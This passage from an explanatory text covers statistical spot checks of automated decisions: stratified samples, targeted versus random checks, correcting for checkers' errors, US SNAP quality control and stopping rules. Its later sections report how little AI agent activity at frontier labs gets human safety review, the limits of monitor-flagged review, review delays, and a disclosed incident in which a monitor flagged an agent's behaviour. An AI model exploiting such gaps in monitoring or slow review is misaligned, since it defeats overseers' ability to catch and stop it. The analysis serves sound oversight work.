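|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk** | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 90 |
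| **High-risk** | 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 100 |
| **All** | 10,000 | 600 | 33 | 1.9% | 190 |

The overall error rate is 190 / 10,000, or 1.9%. Dividing 33 errors by 600 cases would give 5.5%, nearly three times too high. The office has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the work, as in a double-review study that includes extra cases of a rare kind.

The 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate is roughly 1.2% to 3.7%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where the estimate is based on three errors. Drawing 600 cases from the undivided list would have measured the overall rate almost as precisely. But only about 60 of them would have been high-risk, and the interval for that group's 10% error rate would have been about 5% to 20%. With 300 high-risk cases, it is about 7% to 14%, so dividing the sample mainly helps an office that wants to know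 how often its high-risk decisions are wrong.

Yorke weighted a sample in the same way. To test how a language model sorted questions to the British Prime Minister by topic, Yorke drew 1,200 of 9,061 questions, taking 60 from nearly every topic so that rare topics were represented. Questions about government operations made up 17.4% of the full collection but only 5% of the sample, so each sampled question on that topic counted about three and a half times when Yorke estimated how much attention Parliament gave each topic.

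### Random and targeted checks

Checkers can find far more errors if they choose suspicious files rather than random ones. Suppose 190 of the office's 10,000 decisions are wrong, and a checker who examines the 200 most suspicious ones finds 40 errors. A random sample of 200 would contain about four. The targeted check is better for the affected applicants.

But its 20% hit rate measures only the error rate among those 200 files. The other 9,800 decisions contain 150 errors in this example, and the checker would have reported the same 20% if they had contained none or a thousand. The hit rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the system. If the office gets better at spotting suspicious files and the rate rises to 30%, a manager may wrongly conclude that the system has got worse.

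The gap between the two kinds of check can be large in real data too. Yorke tried a rule that would send an output to a human if the model's score for its answer was below 0.99. In the default setup, the rule flagged 36% of outputs. The model's label matched the human one for 69.6% of all outputs and 83.6% of the unflagged ones, which implies about 45% for the flagged ones. If the human labels are correct, someone who checked only flagged outputs would report an error rate of about 55%, when the overall rate was about 30%. They would also miss about a third of the errors, which were in the unflagged outputs. In other setups of the same model, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41% of outputs.

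Selecting the easy cases distorts the result in the other direction. When Yorke kept only the questions to which all eight setups gave the same label, the default setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, even though no labels had changed.

An office needs targeted checks to find and correct errors, and random checks to measure how many there are and to find kinds of error that it doesn't flag. It can combine the two by drawing separate random samples of flagged and unflagged files. This is a stratified sample, and weighting each group's results by its share of all files corrects for sampling the groups at different rates.

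### Correcting for the checker's own errors

The checker misses some errors and raises some false alarms, so the share of decisions that she reports as wrong (the observed rate) follows the same equation as a reviewer's override rate. If the office has measured her catch rate and false-alarm rate, for instance with seeded cases, it can solve that equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

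Suppose a reviewer reports 6% of decisions as wrong, catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct decisions. The estimated true error rate is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03), or about 4.5%. In a sample of 1,000 decisions, about 31 of the 60 errors she reported would be real and 29 would be false alarms, and she would have missed about 13 others. Her misses partly offset her false alarms, so the reported rate is only 1.5 points too high even though almost half of the errors she reported are not real.

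If the checker had reported only 2% of decisions as wrong, the formula would give an error rate of −1.5%, which is impossible. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, she should report about 3% of decisions even when all of them are right. Perhaps she raises fewer false alarms on real files than on the test cases, or the sample happened to include few files that confuse her. In either case, the check could not measure the error rate, and the office should say so rather than publish a figure of 0%.

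The estimate is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the observed error rate is 6%, the true error rate would be 5.9% with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but 3.0% with a false-alarm rate of 4%. To establish that the false-alarm rate is 3%, give or take one percentage point, the office would have to test the checker on about 1,100 correct decisions.

It is usually cheaper to have a second person examine the 60 reported errors. If that person reliably rejects the false alarms, 31 errors (3.1%) remain, and dividing by the catch rate of 70% gives about 4.5% again. The office no longer needs the false-alarm rate, and it avoids overturning 29 correct decisions. It must still divide by the catch rate, because the second person never sees the errors that the checker missed.

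Missed errors also weaken the rule of three. If the checker catches a share *s* of errors, a clean sample of *n* cases gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3 / (*n* × *s*). With a catch rate of 70%, 300 clean cases only support an upper bound of about 1.4%, and the office needs about 430 to support one of 1%.

### Quality control of US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, corrects its spot checks every year for the checkers' errors. It provided $90 billion in benefits in fiscal year 2023, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the program. State agencies decide who is eligible and how much they receive. Federal regulations also make these agencies responsible for checking a sample of those decisions (eCFR, *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose*).

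Each state draws one sample of households that receive benefits and another of households whose benefits it denied, suspended or ended. According to the eCFR, the state's average monthly caseload determines the size of both samples, and the state has to document how it compiled the lists it drew them from.

Chohlas-Wood describes how state auditors go beyond the original file by interviewing the household again and collecting new information about its circumstances. They then work out how much it should have received, and count a difference from the amount paid as an error if it exceeds a tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024.

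The resulting payment error rate is a share of dollars, not of decisions, and overpayments and underpayments are added together instead of cancelling out. Suppose 100 households receive $200 each, but ten of them get $100 too much and five get $100 too little. The state has made errors in 15% of cases, and its net overspending is 2.5% of the total paid, but its payment error rate is $1,500 / $20,000, or 7.5%.

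Federal staff then review a subsample of the state's cases again. eCFR requires this validation for every state in every annual review period. The differences between the federal and state findings do more than show how well the state's auditors work, because USDA uses them to adjust the state's rate. eCFR prescribes linear regression for this:

adjusted average = *F* + *b* × (*S*_all − *S*_sub)

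Here *F* is the average error per case that federal staff found in the subsample, and *S*_sub is the average the state found in those same cases. *S*_all is the state's average for its full sample. The slope *b* is the average increase in the federal finding for each extra dollar of error the state found.

In an invented example, a state finds an average overpayment of $10 in its full sample and $9 in the subsample. Federal staff find $12 in the same subsample. If the slope is 1.1, the adjusted average is 12 + 1.1 × (10 − 9), or $13.10. The federal figure replaces the state's, and the last term adjusts for the subsample happening to contain slightly less error than the full sample. With an average benefit of $200, the overpayment rate rises from 5% to about 6.6%.

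This method needs only a small number of expensive federal reviews, because the state's larger sample provides the precision and the federal subsample removes the bias. But it treats the federal finding as correct, so any mistake that federal and state staff share stays in the published rate.

The national rate was 10.93% in fiscal year 2024 (USDA, 2025) and 10.62% in 2025 (USDA, 2026). USDA says the 2024 rate indicates an unacceptable amount of waste but does not measure fraud. The rate also includes underpayments to households, which "waste" does not describe well.

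States with an error rate of 6% or more have to submit a plan for correcting the causes. From October 2027 they will also have to pay part of the benefits, as Chohlas-Wood explains, starting at 5% of the total. A state that issues $2 billion a year would owe at least $100 million. That gives its auditors a reason to overlook errors, which makes the federal re-review more important. Whether a state has to pay can also depend on whether its rate is 5.9% or 6.1%, a difference that a sample of a thousand households could easily produce by chance.

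The quality-control reviews correct very few errors directly because they cover only sampled households. To lower their error rates, some states assign experienced staff to recheck selected cases before payment. One state projected that three simple rules for choosing those cases would reduce its payment error rate by about 25%, with each income check taking under five minutes.

In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of such targeted reviews, selecting cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags that pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies. Nobody has tested the flagging system in the field, and the result depends on assumptions about it, including that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents. It would miss a job the applicant had never mentioned, which a quality-control interview might uncover. The risk scores came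 from a model trained on earlier quality-control samples, so the targeted reviews depended on random checks. Random checks would also show whether the targeted reviews had reduced errors.

### How much AI agent activity people review

Pistillo and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the companies developing the most advanced AI systems gets dedicated human safety review. The estimate does not count programmers reading an agent's code as part of their normal work.

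The headline figure of 0.01% comes from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, so they must process between 50 and 100 million a week. People review about 50 of those, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%. These numbers cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' work went to people for review. The headline figure is the upper end of that range.

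Finding nothing wrong in 300 random transcripts would bound the rate of bad ones below 1%, whether the 300 came from 10,000 or 100 million, so the low percentage is not a problem in itself. But 1% of 100 million is a million transcripts a week. If people had drawn Anthropic's 50 at random and found nothing wrong, the bound would be 6%, or 3 to 6 million transcripts a week.

The 50 transcripts are what remained of the flagged ones after automated filtering and summarising by AI, not a random sample. Reviewing them is a targeted check that may be a sensible way to find misbehaviour, but it can't bound how often misbehaviour occurs, and it provides no direct evidence about the 99.8% or more of transcripts that the monitors did not flag.

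A company could add a random sample of unflagged transcripts fairly cheaply. If people read 300 a week for a year and found nothing, the bound would fall to about 0.02%, or between 10,000 and 19,000 transcripts a week. This assumes that the readers miss nothing and that the agents stay the same all year, neither of which is likely. The sample would still reveal a common problem that the monitors could not detect.

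Spot checks would not settle whether agents occasionally do something disastrous. To show that such actions occur in fewer than one in a million transcripts, people would have to read 3 million transcripts and find none, which would take 500,000 hours at ten minutes each. Companies have to rely on monitors to catch events this rare, and on planted failures to find out what the monitors and the reviewers who back them up miss.

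### When to stop, and when a check comes too late

Before an office draws the first file, it should decide when the check will end. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of just under 1% and examines 300 cases. Whenever it finds an error, it adds enough cases to bring the 95% upper bound on the error rate back below 1% if they are all clean, and it does this up to four times. A system whose true error rate is 1% then has about a 12% chance of passing, rather than the 5% suggested by the calculation at each stage, because it has five chances to pass.

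A spot check can stop early once its result can no longer change. An office that plans to examine 630 cases and allows two errors can declare a failure at the third error, even if it finds that error in the fortieth case. It should not then report an error rate of 3 in 40, because stopping at an error tends to overstate the rate. To estimate the rate, it has to finish the sample.

The office also needs a rule for pausing the automated system. Suppose 1% of the system's decisions are normally wrong, and the office checks a random 100 every month. If it pauses the system whenever it finds four or more errors, it will do so needlessly in about 2% of months, or once every four or five years. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the first full month's sample has a 74% chance of triggering a pause. Errors that cause people to lose their homes may justify a stricter rule of pausing after a single case.

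Even a good rule takes effect only after a fault has begun to do harm. If a fault appears on the first of the month and the results of that month's check arrive three weeks after the month ends, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a month will have made about 17,000 in the meantime. If the fault makes an additional 4% of them wrong, it will affect almost 700 applicants. The office can apologize and pay them what it owes, which is probably acceptable for most benefits.

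AI agents work much faster than people can check their work. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. Anthropic says that its human reviews almost always take place within a week of the activity. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, the reviews would take almost two years, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could probably speed up in an emergency.

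A later check cannot undo an eviction, a deportation or the release of dangerous software. Decisions like these need a review before they take effect, whatever the error rate in last month's sample. Spot checks can still show how many wrong decisions get past that review.
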